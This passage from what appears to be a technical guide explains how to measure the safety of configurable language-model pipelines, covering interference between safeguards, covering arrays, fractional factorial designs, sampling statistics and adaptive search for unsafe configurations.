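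Blocking even a single message can have lasting effects in an agent with memory, because it changes what the agent stores afterwards. In one conversation, the screening model blocked one message, and only 31% of the agent's later answers matched the unprotected agent's word for word. Average accuracy was 4.7 points higher with screening, but Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit. A defence that never blocked anything had also appeared to change accuracy in one conversation by 9 points, because the stored memories varied between runs.

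An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but the agent with the reranker had used a different model from the unprotected agent. Changing the model without adding any defence lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, about two-thirds of the reported drop. To measure interference, a company has to keep everything else the same when it compares a stack with its parts.

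### Reducing one risk and raising another

Developers can also build safeguards into the base model by training it further or editing its weights. Such a change affects every response, including those unrelated to the risk it targets. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, measured these side effects in 32 models. Of these, 14 were public releases. They made the other 18 by applying six defences to each of three small open models. Each defence was meant to improve safety, fairness or privacy.

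The researchers compared every model with its original version on nine measures, three for each of these areas. They ran each comparison five times with matched random seeds and used a statistical test to check whether the risk had changed by more than the variation between runs. They left out comparisons where both the original risk and the change were very small. Of the 166 remaining comparisons that measured a risk the defence did not target, 128 (77.1%) showed a significant change. The risk rose in 83 of these and fell in 45.

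Chance would produce only about eight significant results in 166 tests at the 5% level, so most of these changes are probably real. Some are very small, with relative changes below 2%, but others would matter to a company. In one small Llama model, a defence that made the model forget private data raised the share of harmful instructions the model did not refuse from 37% to 50%.

To check whether any further training would have had the same effect, Meng, Cong and colleagues trained the original model on mathematics problems for the same number of steps. The share of harmful instructions it did not refuse fell slightly. In each of three other cases, the mathematics training either lowered the affected risk or raised it by less than the defence had.

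The side effects were hard to predict from the type of defence. With one fairness method, the share of harmful instructions that were not refused fell by 3% in a Llama model but rose by 56% in a Gemma model (both relative changes). The measured side effects also depended on the test. After safety training, a Mistral model was no more willing to answer direct questions about private information, but attempts to extract email addresses from its training data succeeded 60% more often. The study excluded external filters, so its 77.1% figure does not apply to guard classifiers.

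The order in which developers apply such defences can matter as well. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, applied pairs of defences to six models, one after the other, for 144 ordered combinations in total. They calculated how much of the first defence's benefit the second one undid:

share undone = (risk after both − risk after the first) / (original risk − risk after the first)

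All three terms refer to the risk that the first defence targets. A value of 1 means the second defence removed all of the first defence's benefit, and a negative value means it increased that benefit.

In 57 of the 144 combinations, the second defence reduced its own target risk but undid some of the first one's benefit. This happened in 30 of the 48 combinations that began with a fairness defence, but in 9 of the 48 that began with a privacy defence. In one Llama model, a privacy defence undid 31% of the benefit of earlier safety training. When the safety training came second, it slightly strengthened the privacy protection.

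Meng, Chen and colleagues trained each combination only once, so another run might turn out differently. Most pairs also gave mixed results across the six models. The clearest exception was a form of safety training on deliberately altered inputs, which undid 19% to 72% of the fairness gain in all six models when it followed either of the two fairness defences. A company that receives a base model with new safety training should therefore measure the model's fairness again, even if the previous version passed.

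## Counting configurations and covering their combinations

Because assembled pipelines can behave differently from their parts, a company has to test configurations, and there are usually too many to test them all. Suppose the help desk can choose among six base models, five templates, four retrievers, four guard arrangements (none, input only, output only or both) and three document counts (1, 5 or 10). It can also turn on a reranker, which reorders the retrieved documents before the model receives them. That makes

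6 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 2,880 configurations

With 400 harmful queries for each, the company would have to generate and judge 1,152,000 responses.

There are far fewer pairs of values, such as a particular model with a particular template. Each of the six models can pair with 18 values of the other settings, each template with 13 values of the settings after it, and so on:

6 × 18 + 5 × 13 + 4 × 9 + 4 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 235 pairs

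Every configuration contains 15 of these pairs, one for each pair of settings, so a small number of configurations can cover them all.

### Covering arrays

A t-way covering array is a set of configurations in which every combination of values of any t settings appears at least once. The table shows a two-way array for four on/off settings. It follows an example pattern from *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026).

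| Row | Strict template | New retriever | Reranker | Output guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | off | off | off | on |
| 3 | off | off | on | off |
| 4 | off | on | off | off |
| 5 | on | off | off | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations (on–on, on–off, off–on and off–off), so five of the 16 possible configurations cover every pair of settings. The proportion needed falls quickly as the number of settings grows. Ten on-off settings have 1,024 configurations, but six are enough to cover every pair.

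The help desk needs at least 30 rows, because each row contains only one of the 6 × 5 = 30 combinations of model and template. Thirty rows are also enough. With the options of each setting numbered from 0, the first 25 rows leave out the sixth model. There is one row for every i and j from 0 to 4, and it uses model i, template j, retriever i + j, guard arrangement i + 2j, document count i + 3j and reranker setting i + 4j, with each sum replaced by its remainder after division by 5. If a setting has no option with that number, the row can use any option. The numbers for any two settings determine i and j, so these 25 rows cover every pair without the sixth model. Five more rows with the sixth model cover the remaining pairs, provided that together they include every option of the other settings.

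These 30 rows are about 1% of the 2,880 configurations. Adding a seventh setting with two options would double the number of configurations to 5,760, but 30 rows could still cover every pair of values. Covering every triple in the original six settings takes at least 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 rows, and covering every combination of four takes at least 480.

### Building an array one setting at a time

Companies normally build covering arrays with software. A well-known method, IPOG, starts with a few settings and adds the others one at a time. *Combinatorial testing*, a reading list from the US standards institute NIST, includes IPOG among the field's fundamental work.

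Suppose the help desk wants to cover every pair of settings for three models (A, B and C), three document counts, an optional reranker and an optional output guard. Ten documents exceed model C's input limit, so the company forbids that pair. This leaves 32 of the 36 configurations.

1. List every allowed combination of the first two settings. There are eight, because C with ten documents is forbidden.
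2. Add the reranker. Go down the rows and give each one the value that covers more new pairs, choosing "off" if there is a tie. Row 1 gets "off". In row 2, "off" would add only one new pair (five documents with the reranker off), but "on" would add two, so the row gets "on". By row 8, all 12 pairs that involve the reranker are present.
3. Add the guard in the same way. The eight rows now include 15 of the 16 pairs that involve the guard. Only model B with the guard on is missing.
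4. Add a row for the missing pair. Its other two settings can take any allowed values.

| Row | Model | Documents | Reranker | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | off | off |
| 2 | A | 5 | on | on |
| 3 | A | 10 | off | on |
| 4 | B | 1 | on | off |
| 5 | B | 5 | off | off |
| 6 | B | 10 | on | off |
| 7 | C | 1 | off | on |
| 8 | C | 5 | on | off |
| 9 | B | any | any | on |

For a three-way array, the method starts with all combinations of the first three settings and counts triples instead of pairs. At every step, it rejects any value that would complete a forbidden combination.

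The method is greedy, meaning it makes the best immediate choice without looking ahead, and here it produced one row more than necessary. In row 5, "off" and "on" each covered one new pair, and the method chose "off". If it had chosen "on", the remaining steps would have covered every pair in eight rows. *SeqTG* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this inefficiency in two widely used greedy tools on 100 randomly generated problems. Covering the last 10% of pairs took about 40% of the rows. The paper's own method uses a greedy tool for the easy pairs and exact optimisation for the rest. Extra rows matter more for a language-model pipeline than for most software because each row may require hundreds of responses.

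Forbidden combinations can also imply unlisted ones. If model C cannot take ten documents and one template works only with ten, model C can never use that template. The software has to work this out, or it will try to cover an impossible pair. Serra and colleagues note that for on-off settings, finding the smallest two-way array is easy without forbidden pairs but NP-hard with them, so no known method is guaranteed to find the smallest array quickly for every large problem.

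### How many conditions a software fault needs

The argument for testing only pairs or triples comes from records of conventional software faults. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* that one condition was enough for 67% of those failures, two or fewer for 93%, and three or fewer for 98%.

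The 2004 paper compares these results with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw involved four conditions. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure required more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on the planning software of a NASA spacecraft, where it revealed over 80% of the errors in the plans but only about half of those in the software's engine and interfaces.

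These records may make faults look simpler than they are. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and a failure that needs an unusual combination is probably harder to reproduce and describe. Still, NIST reports that nobody has since found a failure involving more than six factors.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei warn that testing pairs of settings may miss 10% to 40% of faults or more, and NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six settings for strong assurance. In a system with many settings, this still requires testing only a small fraction of the configurations. The reduction is much smaller for the help desk, which has only six settings. It would need to test at least 480 configurations to cover combinations of four, at least 1,440 for combinations of five, and all 2,880 for combinations of six.

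### When a combination only raises the failure rate

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei illustrate an interaction fault with a program that always fails when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. A single test with both conditions reveals the fault. In a language-model pipeline, a bad combination of model and template might instead raise the unsafe response rate from 2% to 6%. A single harmful query would still get a safe response 94% of the time, so the company would learn almost nothing from testing the pair once.

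Suppose the company runs 100 harmful queries on each row and investigates any row with at least four unsafe responses. It will miss a row with a true unsafe rate of 6% 14% of the time, and it will investigate a row with a true rate of 2% just as often. If 29 of the 30 rows have a true rate of 2%, the company should expect about four false alarms. With 400 queries per row and a threshold of 15 unsafe responses, both error rates fall to about 2%, but the test requires 12,000 responses.

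Finding a bad row does not identify the bad combination. In the five-row array above, only row 1 has more than one setting on. If its rate is high, the cause could be any of the six on–on pairs or a combination of three or four settings. Each row of the help desk's 30-row array contains 15 pairs, and each pair of model and template appears in only one row.

For conventional software, a tester can eliminate any pair that also appears in a row that passed, if the fault always causes a failure. A low rate in another row is weaker evidence, because the rate is uncertain and the pair's effect may depend on other settings. The company can learn more by changing one setting at a time in the bad row. If the rate falls when it changes either the model or the template, but not when it changes anything else, that pair is the likely cause. With one alternative value for each setting, this takes six more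 configurations, or 2,400 more responses.

Guards can hide unsafe combinations of other components. Suppose the new retriever and the reranker together make the base model less safe. In the five-row array, they are on together only in row 1, where the output guard is also on and may block most of the unsafe responses. The company would see a low rate and might later turn off the guard, producing a configuration it never tested. It should therefore judge both the model's response before the output guard acts and what the user receives. During the test, an input guard can likewise label queries without blocking them.

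### An eight-run factorial design

A covering array ensures that combinations of settings appear, but their effects may still be hard to estimate. A factorial design varies several settings together in a balanced way so that the tester can calculate each setting's effect. A full factorial design runs every configuration, and a fractional one runs a selected subset.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator: document retrieval, a compulsory check before the agent finishes, an optional checking tool, and a cheat sheet in the prompt. The researchers used a fractional design, running eight of the 16 combinations and turning the cheat sheet on whenever an odd number of the other three additions was on. The score is the similarity between the agent's files and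 correct ones, from 0 to 1, so it measures quality rather than safety.

| Run | Retrieval | Compulsory check | Optional tool | Cheat sheet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | 0.910 |
| 2 | on | off | off | on | 0.885 |
| 3 | off | on | off | on | 0.919 |
| 4 | on | on | off | off | 0.857 |
| 5 | off | off | on | on | 0.921 |
| 6 | on | off | on | off | 0.893 |
| 7 | off | on | on | off | 0.917 |
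| 8 | on | on | on | on | 0.885 |

The four runs with retrieval average 0.880 and the four without it average 0.917, so retrieval lowered the score by 0.037. This comparison is fair because each of the other additions is on in half the runs in each group. The eight runs also form a three-way covering array, since any three columns contain all eight combinations.

The interactions are harder to interpret because two different pairs of components give the same estimate. Adding the compulsory check changed the average score by −0.018 with retrieval and by +0.0025 without it, which suggests an interaction of −0.0205 between the check and retrieval. Adding the cheat sheet changed the average score by −0.002 with the optional tool and by +0.0185 without it, which also gives −0.0205.

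These results are equal because of the design. In every run where the retrieval and check settings match, the tool and cheat sheet settings also match each other, so the calculation always gives the sum of the two interactions. Both could be about −0.01, or one could be +0.10 and the other −0.12. Statisticians call this aliasing. At a help desk, a company might be unable to tell whether the problem comes from the model with the template or from the retriever with the guard. Here the sum is also small enough to be chance, because repeated runs of the same configuration had standard deviations of up to 0.045.

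A fractional design can still give useful predictions. The researchers later tested the agent with everything except retrieval, a combination not among the eight runs. Adding the four separate effects predicts a score of 0.923, and the measured score was 0.911. The difference of 0.012 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, 0.018, so the prediction was about as accurate as the measurement could confirm.

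### Which interactions are small enough to ignore?

Larger designs can separate pairwise interactions from one another. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses 16 of the 32 combinations of five on-off choices in training small language models. This is enough to separate the pairwise interactions, but each is still mixed with the three-way interaction among the remaining choices. Using half of the combinations mixes each effect with one other, and using a quarter mixes it with three.

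*The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) gives the usual justification for fractional designs, that the interactions mixed with the effects of interest are negligible. In language models, these interactions are sometimes too large to ignore. *SameFact* (2026) measured how much safety facts changed a model's first action, with two framings of the situation and two sets of choices. The interaction between framing and choices was +28.0 percentage points for Mistral and +12.1 for Qwen, and the figures for DeepSeek imply about −24. This is a three-way interaction, because the effect of combining a framing with a set of choices depends on the model. A two-way covering array that includes the model as a setting could easily miss the worst combination.

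*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) found less need for interactions. It tested all 32 combinations of five components of a language-model agent on 100 questions each. After a statistical penalty for extra terms, a formula with only the five separate effects fitted better than one that also included the ten pairwise interactions. However, the study measured correct answers, not safety, and 100 questions per combination may be too few to detect moderate interactions.

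Interactions take more configurations to estimate when settings have more than two options. A formula for the help desk with all separate effects and all pairwise interactions has 149 coefficients: one for the baseline, 18 for the separate effects and 130 for the interactions. Estimating them all requires at least 149 different configurations, although 30 are enough for every pair of options from different settings to appear at least once.

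Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, studied a RAG pipeline with 30,720 possible configurations. They selected 242 to estimate all separate effects and pairwise interactions. They then dropped 63 that used a technique with no measurable benefit in a separate test, and another 12 timed out, leaving 167. These were too few to estimate the 232 coefficients in the full formula.

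The researchers could still compare some predictions with complete pipelines. Separate measurements of the three best retrieval changes predicted a 47% improvement in search quality, but the pipeline that combined them improved by only 17%. For faithfulness (the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support), separate measurements predicted a 28% improvement and the best pipeline achieved 32%. Whether effects add up therefore depends on the measure, so a company cannot assume that settings that combine predictably for answer quality will also do so for safety.

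### Testing the whole grid

If there are few enough configurations, a company can test them all. Hart and Weeger (2026), in *RAG-NIMBF*, present software that does this for RAG pipelines. They chose to test every configuration instead of searching for the best one because a search can find a good pipeline without revealing how the parts interact.

Their grid has 192 configurations: six models, two ways of splitting documents, two chunk sizes, two amounts of overlap between chunks, two retrieval methods and two templates. So far they have run only part of it, using 100 questions per configuration from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They measured the quality of answers and retrieval, but not safety.

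The template's effect depended strongly on the model. Replacing a concise template with a detailed one raised GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness from 0.83 to 0.94 but GPT-OSS-20B's only from 0.76 to 0.77. A retrieval method that favours varied passages raised faithfulness by 5 and 6 points for two models and lowered it by 1 to 4 points for three others.

The smaller differences are uncertain. With the same retrieval settings, measured search quality differed by up to 0.07 between models, even though the model that writes the answer does not affect the search. Hart and Weeger attribute this to differences in the questions used in each run. Such differences could also explain some of the reversals in faithfulness, although averaging over several configurations reduces the risk. An exhaustive sweep therefore needs the same questions in every configuration, as a covering array does.

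Even a small grid can include configurations that are impossible or that duplicate others. One of the two ways of splitting documents ignores the chunk size and overlap, so the four configurations that differ only in those settings are identical. One of the models also works with only one retrieval method. That leaves 110 possible, distinct configurations out of 192. A company should make the same check before it builds a covering array, because rows that differ only in a setting with no effect repeat the same test.

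A two-way array for this grid needs at least 12 rows, one for each combination of a model with a value of another setting. It could reveal a very bad pair of values, but the comparison of the two templates for GPT-4o-mini might depend on two configurations that also differ in retrieval and chunk size. In the full grid, each template has 16 configurations with that model, and both groups contain the same combinations of the other settings.

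### Covering arrays in safety tests

Researchers have used combinatorial testing on neural networks since at least 2018, when *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* presented what it called the first such study. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that the method has recently spread to language models. In safety testing, however, most published examples combine features of the queries rather than parts of a pipeline.

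*ASTRAL* (2025) generates unsafe test prompts by combining a category of harm, a writing style and a persuasion technique. It proposes combinatorial testing to choose a smaller set when there are too many combinations. *STELLAR* (2026), which searches for failures in language-model applications, uses a method based on combinations of four query features as a baseline for its safety tests. Such methods could show, for example, that a model handles questions about fraud well except when they contain slang, but they do not show whether changing the retriever would make the same question more dangerous.

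No published safety study appears to use a covering array to choose configurations of a complete RAG pipeline. The closest examples test every combination of a few choices, as Gringras did with models and scaffolds, and Lee and colleagues did with guards, plant conditions and the safety adviser. Nobody has therefore measured what share of unsafe interactions in such pipelines a two-way or three-way array would find, and the 93% and 98% from NASA's software cannot substitute for that measurement. *TestifAI* (2026) makes a related objection about deep learning in general, that these methods aim to cover combinations but do not predict how a model will behave under them.

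Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe how to combine the two uses of covering arrays in conventional software by running one array of inputs on every configuration in another array. The help desk could likewise test each of its 30 configurations with a fixed set of queries that pairs every harm category with every writing style. If one configuration did badly only on questions about colleagues' files, the company would know which queries to repeat while changing that configuration's settings one at a time.

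## Sampling configurations and queries

A covering array can expose a bad pair of options, but it gives rare and popular options similar weight, so the average risk over its rows is not the risk that users face. Suppose the help desk's maker sells it to other companies, and each customer chooses one of the 2,880 configurations. The maker might want to know how often users get an unsafe response to a harmful query, what share of configurations exceed a risk limit, or how unsafe the worst configuration is. Each question needs a different sample. If most customers use the same ten configurations, the rate of unsafe responses that users get depends mostly on those ten, but the worst configuration may be one that nobody has chosen yet.

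### The average risk to users

To estimate the average unsafe response rate, the maker should sample configurations in proportion to the harmful queries they receive. A configuration that receives 8% of those queries should have an 8% chance of selection at each draw. The plain average of the measured rates is then an unbiased estimate.

This test samples in two stages, first configurations and then queries. With m configurations and n fresh queries for each,

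variance of the estimate = B/m + W/(mn)

B is the variance of the true unsafe rate across configurations, and W is the average variance of a single yes-or-no outcome within a configuration. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

Suppose the average rate is 5% and the configurations' rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Then B = 0.04² = 0.0016. A single outcome has a total variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which leaves 0.0459 for W. The maker can afford 6,000 trials and considers two designs:

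20 configurations × 300 queries: √(0.0016/20 + 0.0459/6,000) = 0.94 points
60 configurations × 100 queries: √(0.0016/60 + 0.0459/6,000) = 0.59 points

More queries would hardly improve the first design. Even with unlimited queries, its standard error would be 0.89 points, because the maker would still have tested only 20 configurations.

Treating the 6,000 outcomes as independent would give a standard error of 0.28 points, less than a third of the correct figure for the first design. Differences between configurations make up only 3% of the variance of a single outcome, but 91% of the variance of the first design's average. A factor with a small share of the variance, like the share Gringras found for scaffolds, can therefore greatly reduce the precision of an average.

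The best design also depends on the resources needed to set up a configuration. If setup takes as many resources as c queries, the most efficient number of queries per configuration is √(c × W/B), or about 54 when c = 100.

The maker needs a pilot test to estimate B, and has to subtract the sampling noise from the variance it measures. With 100 queries per configuration, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, compared with 4 for the true rates. A pilot with only a few configurations is nearly useless for estimating B. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates the problem with simulated ratings from three models. The estimated variance between models was 0.077, but its 95% interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136.

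A pilot on one base model may also be a poor guide to another. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested small models on the same 2,365 science questions in 32 configurations that differed in wording, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples. The main source of variation depended on the model. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the number of worked examples explained 73% of the variance between configurations.

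The choice of judge can add more error than any part of the pipeline. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judging prompt had almost no effect on average (less than 0.5%), but its interaction with the choice of judge accounted for 12.4%. Messing projected that using three judges with three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

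### When every configuration gets the same queries

The two-stage formula assumes fresh queries for each configuration. If all of them get the same n queries, an unusually hard set raises every measured rate at once, and adding configurations does not average this out. With Q for the variance in difficulty between queries, the formula becomes

variance of the estimate = B/m + Q/n + (W − Q)/(mn)

If the queries' unsafe rates have a standard deviation of 10 points (Q = 0.01), the standard error is 1.09 points for 20 configurations with 300 queries and 1.15 points for 60 configurations with 100 queries. The second design loses its advantage because it uses only 100 different queries.

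The maker can drop the Q/n term if it only wants to describe these 100 queries, but it usually wants to describe the queries that users will send, and then it needs the term. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, draws a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population needs wider error bars, and some pairs of models differ significantly only on the benchmark's own questions.

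Shared queries are better for comparing configurations, because a hard set of queries affects both configurations and its effect largely cancels out. The maker should therefore use fresh queries to estimate the average and shared queries to choose between two templates.

### The share of configurations above a limit

Suppose that 5% of configurations exceed the maker's risk limit. The probability that 59 random configurations are all within the limit is then 0.95^59, or 4.8%, and it is even lower if more than 5% exceed the limit. So if the maker draws 59 configurations at random, classifies each correctly and finds none over the limit, it can state with 95% confidence that at most 5% are over. To state with the same confidence that at most a share s is over, the maker needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − s) configurations, rounded up.

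Each configuration must have the same chance of selection here. If the maker sampled in proportion to use, the result would measure the share of use that falls on configurations over the limit. Even 5% of the 2,880 configurations is 144.

The same formula gives the number of queries needed to classify a configuration. To show with 95% confidence that its unsafe rate is below 1%, the maker needs 299 harmful queries without an unsafe response, since 0.99^299 is just under 5%. For a limit of 0.1%, the maker needs 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety benchmarks. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, is good evidence against a 1% rate, but it can hardly distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77.

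These numbers are counts of independent trials, so a tester cannot reach 299 by rewording 30 queries ten times each. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) takes similar care with an AI evaluation system that raised no false alarms on any of 20 components. That result gives an upper limit of 13.9% for the system's false-alarm rate. Counting the components separately under different conditions gives 54 units and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper bases its safety verdict on the 20. Likewise, a tester who runs 20 configurations three times each has still tested only 20 configurations.

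The plan requires 59 × 299 = 17,641 trials, compared with 2,880 × 299 = 861,120 to test all the configurations. But the maker cannot claim 95% confidence, because the first calculation assumed that every configuration was classified correctly. A configuration with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing its 299 queries. If 5% of configurations are at that rate and the rest always pass, a random configuration passes with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9525. All 59 then pass with probability 5.7%, so the confidence is 94.3%. Testing 62 configurations would raise the confidence to 95%.

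This correction works only with fresh queries for each configuration. If all 62 configurations get the same 299 queries and that set happens to be easy, many bad configurations may pass together.

The maker also cannot claim with 95% confidence that all 59 tested configurations are below 1%, because that combines 59 separate claims, each with up to a 5% chance of being wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes the standard remedy of dividing the 5% allowance for error among the claims. Each configuration then gets 5%/59, or 0.085%, and needs 704 clean queries instead of 299.

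A larger practical problem is that good configurations would usually fail the test. A configuration with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of producing at least one unsafe response in 299 queries. The average rate would have to be about one in 25,000 to give an even chance of no unsafe responses in all 17,641 trials. A maker whose configurations average 5% would need a higher limit, and in any case should decide in advance to allow some failures. Allowing one unsafe response per configuration raises the number of queries each one needs to 473, and allowing one configuration over the limit raises the number of configurations needed to 93.

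Testing guards separately does not reduce the total number of failure-free tests needed to support a given limit on the stack's failure rate. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a 2020 result that bounds a system's failure rate from failure-free tests of its components, without assuming that their failures are independent. For a stack that fails only if every guard misses, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the total number of tests across all guards. Two guards with 300 failure-free tests each therefore give a limit of 0.5%, the same as 600 failure-free tests of the whole stack. Multiplying the guards' separate limits of 1% would give 0.01%, but the tests do not justify that figure.

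### Looking for the worst configuration

A random sample of 59 configurations has only a 2% chance of including the worst of 2,880, but it can still be much better than a list of familiar configurations.

In *Test them all, is it worth it?*, Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) tested all 26,257 configurations of JHipster, a program that generates web applications. This gave them a complete record of the failures, which is rare. The tests took 80 machines four nights, after eight person-months of preparation. 35.7% of the configurations failed, mostly because of six interactions between up to four options. JHipster's developers routinely tested 12 configurations, which had revealed none of the six faults. Twelve configurations chosen at random would have included at least one failure 99.5% of the time. The developers presumably tested the configurations they cared about most, which they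 had already made work.

Unsafe responses are harder to detect than programs that fail to build or run, so a language-model pipeline will not give such clear results. The maker can still improve on plain random sampling by dividing the configurations into groups, called strata, and sampling from each. With six base models and four guard arrangements, there are 24 strata of 120 configurations. A plain random sample of 59 would miss about two strata, possibly including the least safe model without guards. To calculate an average from a stratified sample, the maker has to weight each stratum's result by that stratum's share of use.

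Stratified sampling spreads the trials according to what the maker knows beforehand. Adaptive search uses early results to decide what to test next. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used a version called the cross-entropy method to find rare mistakes in school mathematics. They varied the names and numbers in question templates, with about 100,000 variants of each. The same method could vary the settings of a pipeline:

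1. Give every option of each setting an equal probability.
2. Draw several thousand configurations from these probabilities, choosing each setting separately. Run one harmful query on each and record the unsafe responses.
3. Calculate each option's share of the unsafe responses. Weight each response by its configuration's original probability divided by its current one, so that an option doesn't gain merely because the search already favours it.
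4. Move each option's probability a tenth of the way towards that share.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times.
6. Draw the final sample mostly from the new probabilities, but take at least a tenth of it from the original ones, so that every configuration keeps some chance of selection.

The method works well if a few options cause most failures. In one of Kim and colleagues' templates, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, their search took 156 times fewer trials than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. But many of the gains were less than threefold, and on one template there was almost no gain.

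The largest gain also came from a setting unlike a help desk, because Kim and colleagues counted a failure only if most of 16 answers to the same question were wrong. This filters out occasional mistakes. With four answers instead of 16, the gain on that template fell from 156-fold to almost nothing. A help desk's user gets one response, so failures there will probably be more scattered and the gains smaller.

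Choosing each setting separately can also hide an interaction between settings. In the earlier invented table of two models and two templates, each model and each template accounts for half of the unsafe responses. The search would leave the probability of choosing each one at 50% and miss the two bad combinations. To find them, the maker would have to treat each combination of model and template as a single option.

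### Why an adaptive sample needs weights

Suppose a tenth of use falls on configurations with an unsafe rate of 32% and the rest on configurations with a rate of 2%. The average is 5%. An adaptive search might spend half of its trials on the first group, and a simple average of the outcomes would then be

50% × 32% + 50% × 2% = 17%

This describes the search's own sample, not the risk to users. To correct it, the maker multiplies each outcome by the configuration's share of use divided by its share of the trials. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the first group and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the second:

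50% × 32% × 0.2 + 50% × 2% × 1.8 = 5%

The correction fails if the search stops testing some configurations, because no weight can restore a result that the maker never collected. Very small chances of selection are also a problem, because they can give a single unsafe response an enormous weight. Step 6 prevents both problems. If a tenth of the final sample comes from the original probabilities, no weight relative to those probabilities can exceed 10. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses the same kind of mixture to study models' internal workings, and notes that a more aggressive search can find rare failures sooner, but with wider error limits.

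The measured rate of the worst configuration tends to be too high, and weighting does not correct this. If 60 configurations all have a true rate of 5% and each gets 100 queries, the highest measured rate will probably be at least 10% by chance alone. The maker should rerun the apparent worst configurations on fresh queries and report only the new results.

### Predicting untested configurations

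The maker can also fit a statistical model to results from the tested configurations and use it to predict results for the others. *TestifAI* does this for image and text classifiers whose inputs have several kinds of distortion, such as blur and brightness. It tests every combination of one or two distortions, then trains a random forest on the results to predict accuracy with three or four. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which predicts from similar past cases.

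With three distortions at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, testing at most two distortions at a time covered 91 of the 216 combinations. More than 90% of the prediction errors over all 216 were within 10 percentage points, but the 216 include the combinations used for training, which are easier to predict. When the researchers averaged over the untested combinations in which all three distortions were strong, the largest error among the five tasks was 10.9 points. For the same number of tests, starting with single distortions and pairs gave better predictions than choosing combinations at random.

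To use this method, the help desk's maker would choose a standard configuration and test every configuration that differs from it in at most two settings. There are 149 of these, about 5% of the total. An error of 10 points would be far too large for unsafe rates that average 5%, but the errors might be smaller here because unsafe rates vary much less than accuracy does under heavy distortion. A greater concern is that base models and templates don't have natural levels from weak to strong, as distortions do.

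Random forests are also poorly suited to finding the worst case. They predict by averaging past outcomes, so they can never predict an unsafe rate above the highest in their training data. If three settings together produce a rate of 20% but no pair exceeds 8%, the forest will predict at most 8%. *TestifAI* reports a related limitation in its own method, which may misjudge combinations whose effects do not appear in single settings or pairs. Adding a modest number of three-way tests improved its predictions.

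*Pimp My LLM* (Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy, 2026) provides more direct evidence for language models, though not about safety. It examines the settings that control how a model generates text, which allow about 9.37 trillion valid configurations. The study tested 254 of them on three small coding models, with 164 programming problems and ten repetitions. Two sampling tools that cover all pairs of options generated 158 of the configurations, and the rest were random. A random forest trained on four-fifths of the data predicted the share of problems solved in the remaining configurations with an average error of about 1 percentage point.

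This is impressive, but some settings almost destroyed the models' ability to write code, and effects that large are easier to predict than a change in the unsafe rate from 2% to 6%. Covering all pairs also did not guarantee good predictions. For energy use, the forest explained 95% of the variation when trained on all three samples but only 74% when trained on one of the pairwise samples alone.

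The maker can sensibly use such a model to choose what to test next. It can run the configurations with the highest predicted rates, along with some that differ greatly from any tested so far, and then refit the model. The maker should not report the predictions as measurements. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) found that estimates based only on a fitted model inherit that model's errors, while weighted estimates from real tests had almost no bias.

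### Replacing one component

If the maker has tested its pipeline and now wants to replace one part, it can keep some of its results, because the replacement does not change the output of earlier parts. The table applies if the input guard reads only the query, every flag leads to a fixed refusal, and the earlier test ran every query through the whole pipeline, with the guards labelling text but not blocking it.

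| Replaced part | Stored results that remain valid | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Input guard | Documents, responses and the output guard's labels | The new guard on the queries |
| Retriever or reranker | The input guard's labels | The new part and everything after it |
| Template or base model | The input guard's labels and the documents | The model and the output guard |
| Output guard | The input guard's labels, the documents and the responses | The new guard on the stored responses |

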